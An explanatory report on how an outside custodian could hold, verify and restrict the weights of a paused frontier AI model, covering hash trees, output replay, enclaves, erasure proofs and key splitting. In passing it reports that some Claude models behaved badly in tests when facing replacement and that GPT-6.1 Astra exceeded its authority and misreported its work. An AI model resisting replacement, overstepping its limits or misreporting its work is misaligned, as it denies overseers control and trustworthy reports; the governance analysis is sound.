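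To monitor models in use, they also propose strong security that stops the weights from leaving a data centre, together with close monitoring of the data centre itself. If this were applied to a paused model, the weights could stay in the developer's own building, with an outside body controlling whether they leave. This would create no extra copy, and it would suit a large training run that had stopped halfway. It would be less convincing for a finished model that employees had been testing for months, because outsiders could not be sure that all the copies were still in the building.

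### Holding the key instead of the weights

Model locking also leaves the file with the developer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a version in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips, or chips held by a trusted oversight body, can decrypt and run the model. Researchers can train and test the model in authorised settings, but the developer needs a key from the oversight body to deploy it or transfer it elsewhere.

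This is the closest published idea to sole custody. The developer could keep any number of copies of the encrypted file, because none of them would work outside the authorised settings. The custodian would hold a key that can be as short as 32 bytes, while the weights might fill two terabytes. It would have to guard the key very carefully, because losing it could mean losing the model.

The scheme has to be in place before training starts, because a developer that pauses a model trained on ordinary chips may have unencrypted copies on many servers, and encrypting one copy does not protect the others. Locking also restricts deployment but not development, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* recommends pairing it with other measures, such as limits on training compute. To enforce a pause in training, the custodian would also have to withdraw the developer's permission to train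 and test.

Detection is also a weak point. The paper suggests watching for unauthorised public releases by known developers, which would catch a company that sold a locked model but miss one that had broken the lock and was using the model privately.

### What the US government can ask for

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing programme for advanced AI in the US Department of Energy. As introduced, the bill would let the department demand any materials it needed for the programme, including model weights, code and training data. A developer that refused could not deploy its model commercially and would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

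Under the bill, the developer would keep its own weights, but the department could demand a copy to test for dangers such as loss of control. This power to obtain weights for evaluation is different from a duty to preserve them as evidence, though it would give the department most of what it needs to hold a deposit. During a pause, the fines would matter more than the ban on deployment, which would put little pressure on a developer that had already decided not to release the model.

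The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and had evidently not become law by August 2026. That month, De Mooy (2026) wrote in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the government's reviews of frontier models seemed to have no legal basis beyond the pressure it could put on developers.

Those reviews stem from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026. It directs a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. "Access" could mean anything from an online connection to a full copy of the weights. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the White House has said it will keep the framework secret. Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, and asks whether it would prevent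 developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could not easily use a foreign or international custodian.

The 30-day period also suits paused models badly because it is counted back from a release date, and a shelved model such as GPT-6.1 Astra has none. A developer could presumably remove a model from the review by cancelling its release, just when outsiders would most want the model examined.

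The government can stop the use of a model without holding its weights. De Mooy reports that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days during the same summer. Anthropic presumably kept its weights throughout, since the shutdown ended. A legal order may therefore halt a model more quickly than taking custody of it would, but it gives outsiders no record of what they have halted.

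### Weights at Los Alamos

At least one government site has hosted a frontier developer's weights. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the United States. The model deployed was o3, one of OpenAI's most capable at the time, and the laboratory has run it on a classified network. OpenAI intended it for scientists at Los Alamos and at the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia national laboratories.

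The laboratory received a working copy of o3 to use in its research, while OpenAI kept its own copy and continued to sell access to the model elsewhere. Nobody intended the arrangement to prove anything about the weights. Legally, it is closer to a software licence than to escrow.

OpenAI's arrangement with Los Alamos shows that a leading developer will let its weights run on a government's computers, at least when the site has unusually strong security and the developer values the customer. A regulator asking for a paused model would offer much less in return. The qualities that make Los Alamos a capable host could also make it an awkward custodian, because a laboratory that wants to use powerful models has an interest in opening the deposit.

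### Anthropic as its own custodian

In November 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it puts to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic's reasons included that some Claude models had behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement, and that the models might have preferences that matter morally.

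Under its promise to preserve model weights, Anthropic keeps the weights itself and remains free to use or modify the models. Outsiders have only its word that the files exist. The promise also ends if the company shuts down, which is the event that software customers most often want escrow to cover. It might not cover a model that Anthropic paused halfway through training, since Anthropic would not have released the model or used it much.

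A simple test could at least let outsiders check whether Anthropic still has the files, instead of taking its word. The developer would divide the weights into small blocks and publish one hash computed from all of them. Later, a checker would request some blocks at random, and the developer would return each one with a short chain of hashes linking it to the published hash. If 1 percent of the blocks were missing, the chance that 460 random requests would all miss them is 0.99 to the power 460, or about 1 percent. With blocks of four kilobytes, the checker would see less than two megabytes of a two-terabyte file, and more elaborate versions of the test avoid revealing even that.

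The developer could still pass the test by publishing the hash of a worthless file and preserving that file, so somebody would have to examine the original once. After that, the test would give outsiders regular evidence that the model still existed, without creating another copy that could be stolen. This may be better than a deposit for a developer that only wants to show it has preserved an old model.

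A developer can prove that it has a file by answering questions that nobody could answer without it. But it cannot prove that it has deleted the file by failing to answer, because a developer hiding a copy can also fail to answer. This kind of proof therefore cannot show that a custodian holds the only copy.

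## How could a custodian tell that the deposit is the real model?

A developer may mislead a custodian by depositing an older or weaker model than the one it paused, or by depositing the right weights without something the custodian needs to run them or resume their training. Either could happen by accident. For example, a training run leaves many checkpoints that look alike, so an engineer could easily send the wrong one.

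The custodian will usually find out about missing parts when it tries to run the model. Confirming that it is the real model is harder, because the custodian needs something from before the deposit to compare it with, such as a hash, a set of test scores or a record of what the model wrote. It makes sense to start with the comparison that takes the least work.

### Matching the files to an earlier hash

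The custodian first checks the deposited files against the hash that the developer published when it paused the model. This takes a few hours at most, even for two terabytes. The developer may have hashed the wrong model, so a hash from before the pause is stronger evidence. Ideally, the developer published that hash with the model's original test results, when it had little reason to prepare a decoy.

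The random-block test that could check whether Anthropic still has its old weights relies on a hash tree. A hash tree also lets one published hash cover many files that different people may need to check separately. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposes using one to verify training records. The developer hashes each block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. It signs the root so that nobody can replace it. The proof for any block needs only one neighbouring hash from each level. A 2.1-terabyte model in four-kilobyte blocks has about 500 million blocks but only 29 levels of pairing, so the hashes in the proof take up less than a kilobyte.

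The custodian holds all the weights and could check them by hashing the whole file, but a published Merkle root can also cover the tokenizer, code, test results and logs of the model's outputs. The developer could then show the logs to an outside auditor without showing the weights, and the auditor could check the logs against the root. The developer also could not rewrite the logs without detection after learning which ones the custodian wanted to see.

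### Loading and running the model

The custodian should install the model on its own machines, with no help from the developer beyond the deposited instructions. If the tokenizer is missing or the code doesn't match the weights, the model will fail to load or produce nonsense.

Smaller gaps are harder to notice. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on cryptographic proofs of model outputs, warns that a hash of the main weights is not enough to identify the whole system. The record must also specify the normalization parameters (numbers that rescale the model's intermediate results), the tokenizer version, the rule for choosing each piece of text, and the software version. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's serving software that stopped it from choosing the likeliest pieces of text. For weeks, the company's models sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters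 into answers to English questions. A custodian with the right weights and a similar bug might wrongly conclude that it had received a different model.

| Part of the deposit | What the custodian needs it for | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Everything | Hash, then replay |
| Tokenizer and inference code | Running the model at all | Load the model and ask it questions |
| Settings, instructions added to every conversation, software versions | Getting the same answers as the developer did | Replay |
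| Surrounding tools, such as safety filters, search and the program that lets the model carry out tasks | Seeing what the model could do as a product | Repeat some of the developer's longer tests |
| Optimizer state, position in the training data, state of the random-number generator | Resuming training | Train for a few steps and compare |
| Logs and test results | Comparing the deposit with the model in use | Hash, then replay |

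Asking the model questions does not test the optimizer state, which could be corrupt or missing even if the model answers perfectly. The custodian could test it by repeating the training steps between two neighbouring checkpoints, as Chan and colleagues' data trust would do to check a training run. The developer would have to deposit both checkpoints and the data it used between them. In practice, the custodian would have to tolerate small differences between its result and the second checkpoint, although Berghoff assumes that training repeats exactly. The custodian would also need a training cluster, so this check is probably worth its cost only if the agreement guarantees that the developer can resume the run.

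### Comparing test scores

The custodian can then give the model the same tests the developer ran. A much lower score suggests a weaker model, but may also mean the custodian ran the test differently. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) tested Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. A compressed version, with each weight rounded to four bits, scored 51.4 percent. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 percent on different hardware, and they cite a published score of 66.7 percent, which they attribute to a different style of prompt. The scores span 15 points, although the only change to the model was the rounding.

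Each test had 500 questions, and with scores in this range, chance alone can move the result by about four points either way. Two successive versions of a model may differ by less than that. A developer that wanted to pass off a weaker model as the real one could also train it on the test questions.

Unflattering scores are more useful than flattering ones for identifying a model. For example, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its work more often than its predecessor. If the deposited model lacks those faults, the custodian should suspect that it is the wrong checkpoint or one that OpenAI has since repaired.

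### Replaying logged outputs

Replay compares the deposited model's output with a record of what the developer's model wrote. But the same weights don't always give the same answer to the same input. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave one large model the same input 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness turned off, and got 80 different outputs.

Rounding can make the same model give different outputs. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) may change the order depending on its design, its software and how many customers' requests it is handling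 at once. In some models, other customers' requests can also affect which parts of the network process a given piece of text.

Such differences matter only when two continuations are almost tied. A model writes in short pieces of text called tokens, and it scores every possible token for each position. In a common method, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines the noise, so a custodian that knows the seed can reproduce it.

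Karvonen and colleagues use this to measure how far a logged token is from the one that the reference model would have chosen. If *s* is a token's score, *g* its noise and *T* the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is), the gap is

(*s* + *Tg* for the custodian's token) − (*s* + *Tg* for the logged token).

The gap is zero when the tokens are the same and small when rounding has changed which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. A large gap, or too many small ones, points to a different model or different settings. The custodian feeds the whole logged conversation into the model at once and checks every position, rather than having the model write the answer again. This is several times faster, and it keeps an early difference from affecting the later comparisons.

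In tests on three open models, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. The method could distinguish the original from a copy with weights rounded to four bits almost perfectly within 300 tokens, a couple of paragraphs of text. Detecting subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens. When the original and the checker used different hardware, one model's output varied so much that a small change in temperature was hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. On matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect that change.

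These results are encouraging for a custodian, because rounding the weights changes a model far less than replacing it with one from a year earlier. But Karvonen and colleagues did not test neighbouring checkpoints from the same run, which could be nearly identical. The custodian also has to know exactly how the developer's software uses the seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second common method of choosing tokens, and replaying a log with the wrong method would produce mismatches even if the weights were right.

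The tolerance for rounding may eventually become unnecessary. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) point out that many systems already give bit-for-bit identical results if the hardware, the software and the grouping of requests stay the same. They add that DeepSeek has published software that does this for a frontier model, apparently with little loss of speed. A deposit agreement could therefore require the developer to record a few hundred answers in this mode, on named hardware, on the day of the pause. The custodian could then require an exact match.

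### Comparing answers without the seeds

Ordinary logs may not include seeds, and text saved by customers will not include them either. Without seeds, the custodian has to judge whether two sets of answers appear to come from the same model.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers to the same prompts, position by position. If answers agree more within each set than between the sets, the two sets probably have different sources. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test typically detected 77 percent of altered models while wrongly flagging 5 percent of unaltered ones. It often detected further training of only 42 steps. It always detected the substitution of a different model, except for some pairs within Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters of substitutions.

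"Model Equality Testing" reports tests of 31 commercial services that ran Llama models, 11 of which gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some of these companies may have altered the model to make it cheaper to run, and others may have only used different settings. A custodian that compared a deposit with such a service could reject a genuine deposit.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed to allow for honest differences in set-up, such as a different temperature or a standard instruction. The test measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer. Honest differences shift this measure for all the answers together, so the test first corrects for the shift. It then counts the answers that are still very unlikely and compares the count with what a range of honest set-ups would produce.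 On 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 7 percent. When one answer in ten came from another model, the test needed only 200 requests to catch most of the substitutes at least two-thirds of the time. Two older tests, including Gao and colleagues' method, caught none in the comparison once they had to allow for the same honest differences.

The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, which a developer might deposit by mistake or as a decoy. In one setting, the test almost never detected it, even when it wrote a quarter of the answers. A false deposit is easier to detect in one respect, because every answer comes from the wrong model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) examines complete substitution among 16 models, or 240 ordered pairs. With 250 requests per test, honest service was distinguishable from substitution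 on average in every pair, including pairs from the same family.

Most tests of this kind need the claimed model's weights or a trusted source of its answers, so outsiders usually can't apply them to closed models. A deposit would supply the weights, and the custodian could use them to score text that the developer's model had written for other people. Less of this text exists for a model that was never released. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the custodian would depend on OpenAI's internal records and anything outside testers had kept.

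### Testing the weights without seeing them

A developer may not want the custodian's staff to handle readable weights, and the custodian may not want the developer to see its test questions. Confidential computing can keep both secret. A processor sets up a protected area, called an enclave, and encrypts its memory so that the machine's operator can't read it. The processor also hashes each layer of software as it loads and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both sides check the signature and confirm that the enclave is running the software they agreed on. The developer sends the weights and the custodian sends its questions only after this check, and the enclave releases only the agreed results.

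*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller closed models, on safety questions that no model had seen. AVERI, an organisation that audits AI systems, encrypted the questions and judged the answers. It still had to trust Google to some extent, because the team could not open all of Google's code for inspection and Google's own service verified the signatures. AVERI accepted this in a friendly trial, but a custodian guarding against a dishonest developer would want someone else to verify the signatures.

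In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the enclave hashes the weights, the test program and the questions, and signs those hashes together with the score. This would be useful for a deposit because anyone could see that a particular score belongs to a particular file. Their prototype ran on ordinary processors and produced about two tokens per second, against 202 on a GPU without an enclave. The overhead is much lower on GPUs that support enclaves. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts it below 7 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion, but adds that the industry has achieved low overhead partly by giving up protection against physical attacks.

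Scher and Thiergart had raised the same concern in 2024. They consider the method mostly solved in principle, since an inspector can compare the signed hash of a tested model with that of the model in use. But they note that Nvidia did not design its enclaves to resist advanced physical attacks, and that AI chips had not been tested enough in the real world for anyone to be confident in their security. Nvidia's enclaves also worked on only one GPU at a time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes this as the central limitation. Trask and colleagues used a single GPU and list clusters as their next step. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, would need at least 27 GPUs of the kind they used.

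Cryptographic proofs could in theory replace trust in the chip, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about a month for a 1,000-token answer. For now, a custodian with a frontier model would probably need a guarded room and inspectors the developer trusts, though Scher and Thiergart warn that inspectors also bring security risks.

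### If the developer controls the logs

Replay shows only that the deposited model could have produced the logged answers. A developer could have a weaker model answer several thousand prompts, then deposit that model with those answers as its logs, and every replay would succeed. *Seal, Then Sample* makes the same point about its own proofs, which show that a computation is correct but not that the developer performed it earlier.

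More detailed logs don't solve this. *TOPLOC* (2025) describes how to store compact fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, and Karvonen and colleagues can detect a compressed model from just two tokens with their own version. But they acknowledge that a developer could take any text, run it through the model afterwards and record perfect fingerprints.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes two requirements for a record. A record is faithful if repeating the work gives the recorded result, and unique if the developer could not feasibly have produced it except by doing that work. Repeating the work tests only whether the record is faithful. For uniqueness, the paper proposes further rules, including one that any model in large-scale use must have a declared training history. That rule would expose a decoy with an invented history, but not a real older model,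 because its history is genuine.

The custodian needs records of the model's answers that did not come from the developer. If the model was ever on sale, customers will have saved some. If it was never sold, outside testers may have transcripts, which the custodian should get directly from them. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, so the records must come from the same version as the deposit.

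Cankaya and colleagues propose a more systematic source of records, in which devices on a data centre's cables would hash everything that enters or leaves. The developer would keep the data and later have to produce whatever an inspector selected. If one record in a thousand were false, checking 3,200 at random would give a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The inspectors' own equipment would compute the hashes, so the developer could not rewrite the logs after a pause. But nobody has yet tested the full design in practice, and the devices would have to be in place while the model was still in use.

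Without outside records, a custodian can confirm that it holds a complete, working model that matches the developer's description, but it cannot rule out that the developer paused a different, stronger model.

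## Can a deposit stop the developer from using the model?

A copy deposit does not stop the developer from running, selling or further training its own copy. The deposit agreement might forbid all of this, but then the restraint comes from the developer's promise, and the custodian's copy is only evidence for a later dispute.

Under sole custody, the developer would lose the ability to use the model. It could arrange this by deleting every copy except the custodian's, or by keeping only encrypted files while someone else held the key. Both methods fail if the developer keeps a readable copy after claiming to have given them all up.

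### Finding the copies

Even a developer that wants to delete a model must first find every copy. A frontier model that employees have been testing for months probably exists in dozens of places.

| Where a copy may be | Why it is there | Why it is hard to clear |
|---|---|---|
| Servers that run the model | Each group of GPUs loads its own copy | Software starts and stops these servers automatically, often in several data centres |
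| Backups | Protection against failures and mistakes | Operators set them up to survive deletion |
| Neighbouring checkpoints | Training saved them at intervals | Their hashes differ, and they may be almost as capable |
| Compressed versions | They are cheaper to run | Their hashes differ, and they fit on smaller drives |
| Employees' experiments | Research and debugging | The files may have unhelpful names and no clear owner |
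| Outside hosts and testers | Special contracts or evaluations | The developer doesn't control the machines |

The last row can be awkward. OpenAI could not delete every copy of o3, for example, without the cooperation of a nuclear weapons laboratory.

### Proving that a machine is empty

A machine can prove that it has deleted a file by showing that it has no room left for it. *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes how to do this for small devices such as the sensors in power and water networks. A more powerful computer, the verifier, sends the device as many random bits as its memory can hold. The device writes them over its old contents and sends them back. If they all match, the old contents are gone, because random data can't be compressed and the device had no space for both.

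This proof relies on physical conditions, whereas most cryptography relies on some calculation being too hard for a cheat to carry out. The verifier must know how much memory the device has, the hardware must be unmodified, and the device must not communicate with anyone else during the proof. The device also needs a small read-only program, which malicious software can't alter, to receive and return the bits.

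Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also describe a version with a short reply. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) explains that the device computes a hash of the random data, using the last bits it receives as the key. It can't start the calculation early, so it has to store all the data until the key arrives.

A device can defeat either version by keeping its old contents, forwarding the random data to another machine and passing on that machine's reply. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols to deal with this. The verifier sends a series of quick questions and times the replies, so that a distant helper would answer too late. Gil-Pons and colleagues found that the existing protocols were practical on three microcontrollers,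 the largest with 440 kilobytes of memory, although slow devices could take several seconds. The illustrative model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up nearly five million times as much space.

A data centre's size would not rule out the method. Over a 10-gigabit link, a verifier could fill a 30-terabyte drive in under seven hours and read it back in the same time, and it could check many drives at once. The physical conditions are harder to meet. Many solid-state drives have spare capacity that ordinary software can't reach, and 7 percent of a 30-terabyte drive would be enough to hold all 2.1 terabytes of the model. Timing the replies would not help much, because a neighbouring server can often send data from memory faster than a drive can read its own contents. Inspectors would probably have to unplug each machine from the network.

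The process also erases everything else on the drive, so the developer would move the files it wanted to keep before the test, and any encrypted file among them could be the model. Gil-Pons and colleagues also note that these protocols aim to remove malicious software and don't guarantee that erased data is beyond forensic recovery. For a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars, shredding the drives might be simpler and more convincing.

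Neither shredding drives nor perfectly proving their erasure can rule out a copy on a drive that the inspectors never saw. The developer could erase ten thousand drives in front of them and still keep the weights on one pocket-sized drive at home.

### The forgotten smallpox vials

The history of smallpox shows that a search can miss copies even when nobody is trying to hide them. After the World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, it recommended keeping the virus only at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in the United States and a state research centre in Russia.

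On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, was preparing to move a laboratory off the National Institutes of Health (NIH) campus near Washington when they found 12 cardboard boxes on a shelf in a shared cold room. The boxes held 327 vials, six of them labelled as smallpox virus. The vials dated from about 1946 to 1964 and were older than the building (FDA, 2016). Investigators could not establish who had made them or how they had got there. Relias Media's *Live smallpox long forgotten at the NIH* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) confirmed overnight that the virus's DNA was present.

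The FDA acknowledged that it had not fully inventoried its laboratories in 1980, or in 2003, when the government introduced new controls on dangerous pathogens. Even a careful inspector might have looked in the wrong place for the smallpox vials found at NIH, because they were in an ordinary cold room and the official stocks are in liquid-nitrogen freezers. *Vials of Smallpox Virus Found Unsecured at NIH* (Reardon, 2014) quotes the virologist Peter Jahrling on finding any others: "You could lock down and count every ampoule and still not find it."

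The CDC destroyed the six vials in February 2015 while WHO officials watched. The officials could confirm that those vials were destroyed, but not that no others existed. Similarly, an inspector who watched a developer erase its drives could not confirm that no other copies of the weights existed.

Weights are easier to search for in some respects. Software can scan every connected drive for a known hash or a suspiciously large file, whereas someone had to open the boxes at the NIH. Running a stray copy also takes a few dozen GPUs, but a frontier developer already has tens of thousands running, so a few dozen would hardly stand out. A developer hiding a copy would encrypt it too, which changes the hash.

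A developer could adopt some of the FDA's remedies. The agency made one named person responsible for each storage unit, required an up-to-date electronic inventory, and planned unannounced audits. Departing scientists have to transfer or destroy their hazardous samples. A developer could keep a similar register of every copy of a model from the start of training. Keeping the register would uncover most forgotten copies, and anyone hiding one would have to falsify records that other employees could check. The register still wouldn't prove that no copy remained. At best, a named executive could swear that a thorough search had found none, and face penalties if that were false.

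### Splitting a key among five holders

Model locking, in which the custodian holds only the decryption key, seems to avoid the search. But a custodian with the whole key could lose it, sell it or give in to pressure. Secret sharing reduces this risk by dividing the key among several holders. In a three-of-five scheme, any three holders can recover the key, while any two learn nothing about it.

The usual method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a curve. Suppose the key is the number 7. The person setting up the scheme picks two more numbers at random, say 3 and 2, and uses all three to write

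*f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*².

The five holders receive the values of *f* at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The key is the value at *x* = 0. Three points are enough to fix a curve of this type, so the first three holders can work out the key:

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7.

If just the first two holders meet, they can work out only that the key equals the third holder's number minus 27. Every possible third number gives a different key. Real systems use very large numbers and do the arithmetic with remainders, so someone with two shares has no reason to think any key is more likely than another.

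With three-of-five sharing, the model can still be recovered if two holders lose their shares, and two holders who collude can't open it. This works only if the holders are independent of each other and of the developer. Private.me, a software vendor, offers an early version of a tool that splits the weights between storage sites instead of splitting a key. Splitting the weights with Shamir's method would waste storage, because each share is as large as the secret. Five shares of the illustrative model would take up 10.5 terabytes, while five shares of a 32-byte key take up 160 bytes.

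Splitting the key among holders, however many there are, restrains the developer only if no unencrypted copy of the model survives. A developer that trains a model in the ordinary way and then encrypts it therefore has to find and delete every readable copy. A developer that generates the key can also keep a copy of it before handing out the shares, so the holders should generate the key with their own equipment.

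The deposit is also vulnerable when the holders open it. Once three of them combine their shares, the whole key exists on a computer, and whoever controls that computer may be able to copy both the key and the weights. An agreement that let the developer run safety tests for one week could leave it with a permanent copy of the model.

### Releasing the key only to approved software

Confidential computing can narrow this gap by giving the key to a particular program instead of a person. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential-computing software, released a draft standard called the Weight Custody Manifest for this purpose. A model's builder can use it to send weights to a customer's machines without letting the customer read them. Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes how it works:

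1. The builder and the custodian sign a manifest, a file that identifies the weights and sets the conditions for using them. The conditions include a hash, called a measurement, of each approved version of the software that runs the model.
2. The custodian operates a key broker, a service that controls the decryption key. The encrypted weights can be on the customer's machines.
3. When the customer starts the software in an enclave, the software requests a challenge from the broker. The challenge is fresh and works only once, so nobody can reuse old evidence.
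4. The processor signs a statement that ties together the challenge, the software's measurement and a temporary public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the software in that enclave can decrypt it. If the conditions require a GPU, the GPU has to provide evidence too.
5. The broker checks the signatures, the measurement and the age of the evidence, and confirms that nobody has revoked the approvals.
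6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. Someone who relays the messages can't read the model's key.
7. The software has to renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

The custodian could approve a program that runs safety tests on the paused model and refuse programs that train it or serve it to customers. The developer's researchers could then keep studying the model during the pause, and the custodian could stop them by not renewing its approval. Neither a plain copy deposit nor a locked vault lets the custodian allow some uses and block others.

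But Siddique told Help Net Security (*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*) that the standard "protects the model from the customer". It doesn't stop the developer from using the model, because the developer has readable weights before the process begins and none of the seven steps removes them. The lock would restrain a developer only if it were in place from the start of training, as in model locking, or if the developer first deleted its readable copies.

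The public tests of the standard are also limited. In Siddique's demonstration, the broker released a key to software with the approved measurement and refused it to a modified version, but the demonstration used synthetic evidence and a placeholder key, and it loaded no weights. The standard passed all 91 of its published checks, which Siddique describes as a self-test and not an independent certification. Help Net Security points out that the checks use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs. The checks show that the code makes the right decisions when the evidence is genuine, but not that real hardware would keep the weights secret.

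OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real hardware, including one Nvidia H100 GPU and separate AMD and Intel servers, but a frontier model would need a cluster of GPUs.

Siddique acknowledges two other gaps. A measurement identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe, so if the approved program has a function that exports the weights, the enclave will run that function too. The custodian would have to review the code for such functions, and limits on how much data can leave the building would help if the review missed one. The custodian would also need separate proof that the key was wiped in the seventh step, because a program can record that it has stopped while the key is still in the machine's memory.

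Physical attacks are the hardest to stop. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it came from a genuine processor or from someone who has extracted the processor's secret key. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks, side channels (clues such as timing or power use that reveal what a chip is doing) and a corrupt administrator of the key service. A company that rents out its model may accept these risks, because most customers won't take a chip apart. A developer that wants its own frontier model back has far more money, skill and motive than most customers. The machines should therefore be on the custodian's premises, where the developer can't open them.

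The technology may improve for commercial reasons, even if no one uses it for a pause. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar system for companies that want to run proprietary models on their own machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sets out principles for serving a model while protecting its weights and its users' data.

### What the developer would give up

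A developer that gave up every copy of the model would still have the data, code and staff to train a similar one. Sole custody would therefore delay the developer for about as long as retraining takes. On the LessWrong estimate for GPT-6.1, that could be as little as a week if the developer had kept the base model, or months if the custodian held the base model too.

Surrendering a released model would immediately cut off its users, including businesses that had built products on it, much as the export control order cut off access to Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days. With a shelved model such as GPT-6.1, which has no customers, the developer would lose only its internal use of the model and whatever it hoped to earn from it later. A developer therefore loses least by surrendering a model before release, though giving up the base model with it would still be a significant loss.

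Safety research would suffer when it was most needed. Researchers would want to know why GPT-6.1 misbehaved, for example. They can learn something by asking the model questions, but they need the weights to examine its internal calculations or test a repair. Similarly, the WHO recommended in 1996 that all remaining stocks of smallpox virus be destroyed by June 1999, but the American and Russian laboratories still have theirs, partly because some scientists think the virus is useful for research.

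A custodian could let researchers work on its premises. Running the illustrative model takes at least 27 GPUs, which would cost about $600,000 a year at an assumed rent of $2.50 per GPU per hour. Experiments that retrain the model would need many more GPUs. The approval process might be a bigger nuisance than the cost. Researchers change their code constantly, each change produces a new measurement, and someone would have to review each new version before the broker released the key. The custodian could approve a general-purpose research program instead, but that would create more ways to get the weights out.

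The developer would also depend on the custodian to get its model back. The custodian might lose the key, go bankrupt or refuse to return the weights because a government told it to. Attestation can't prevent this because whoever operates the machines can still switch them off, as NVIDIA acknowledges. A second custodian with another encrypted copy would protect against accidents, though it would give thieves another target.

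Getting the weights back late could be almost as damaging to a developer as losing them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1, and at that pace a model held up by a year-long dispute would be several versions out of date when the developer got it back. Before deleting its own copies, a developer would reasonably want a fixed date for the custodian's decision and a quick way to appeal it.

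## What does the deposit show about later models?

A developer that deposits a paused model will probably go on to release others, as OpenAI did seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Outsiders will want to know whether the new model came from the paused one, and some will doubt that the developer stopped training at all. The deposit bears on three separate claims:

- The paused model existed by the date of the deposit.
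- The developer made a later model from the paused one.
- The developer trained no later model.

A dated deposit proves that the model existed by that date. It can also help show that a later model descends from the deposited one, if the custodian can examine both. It can't rule out further training, because the stored file contains no record of what the developer's computers did after the deposit.

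### What the date proves

The custodian's receipt shows that the developer had finished the model by the date on the receipt, though it may have finished a year earlier. Either the receipt or a hash published the same day protects an honest developer. If a regulator accuses the developer of training a model during the pause, it can disprove the accusation by showing that the model's hash matches one from before the pause.

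A missing record is harder to interpret, because a model the custodian has never seen may be new or may be one the developer had all along. On the day of the pause, the developer could reduce this doubt by publishing the root of a hash tree that covers every checkpoint it has. This would reveal nothing about the checkpoints and take very little effort. If the developer later released a model that it couldn't trace to that root, the model would be either new or previously concealed, and the developer would have to explain it in either case.

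### Comparing the weights of two models

Tests of whether one model was trained from another work best when the tester has the weights of both. A language model consists of layers. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit computes one number from the layer's input. Developers set the units' weights randomly before training, so there is no reason to expect the fifth unit in one model to resemble the fifth unit in a model trained separately. Further training of an existing model changes its weights but usually leaves each unit in its place, so the fifth unit stays recognisable.

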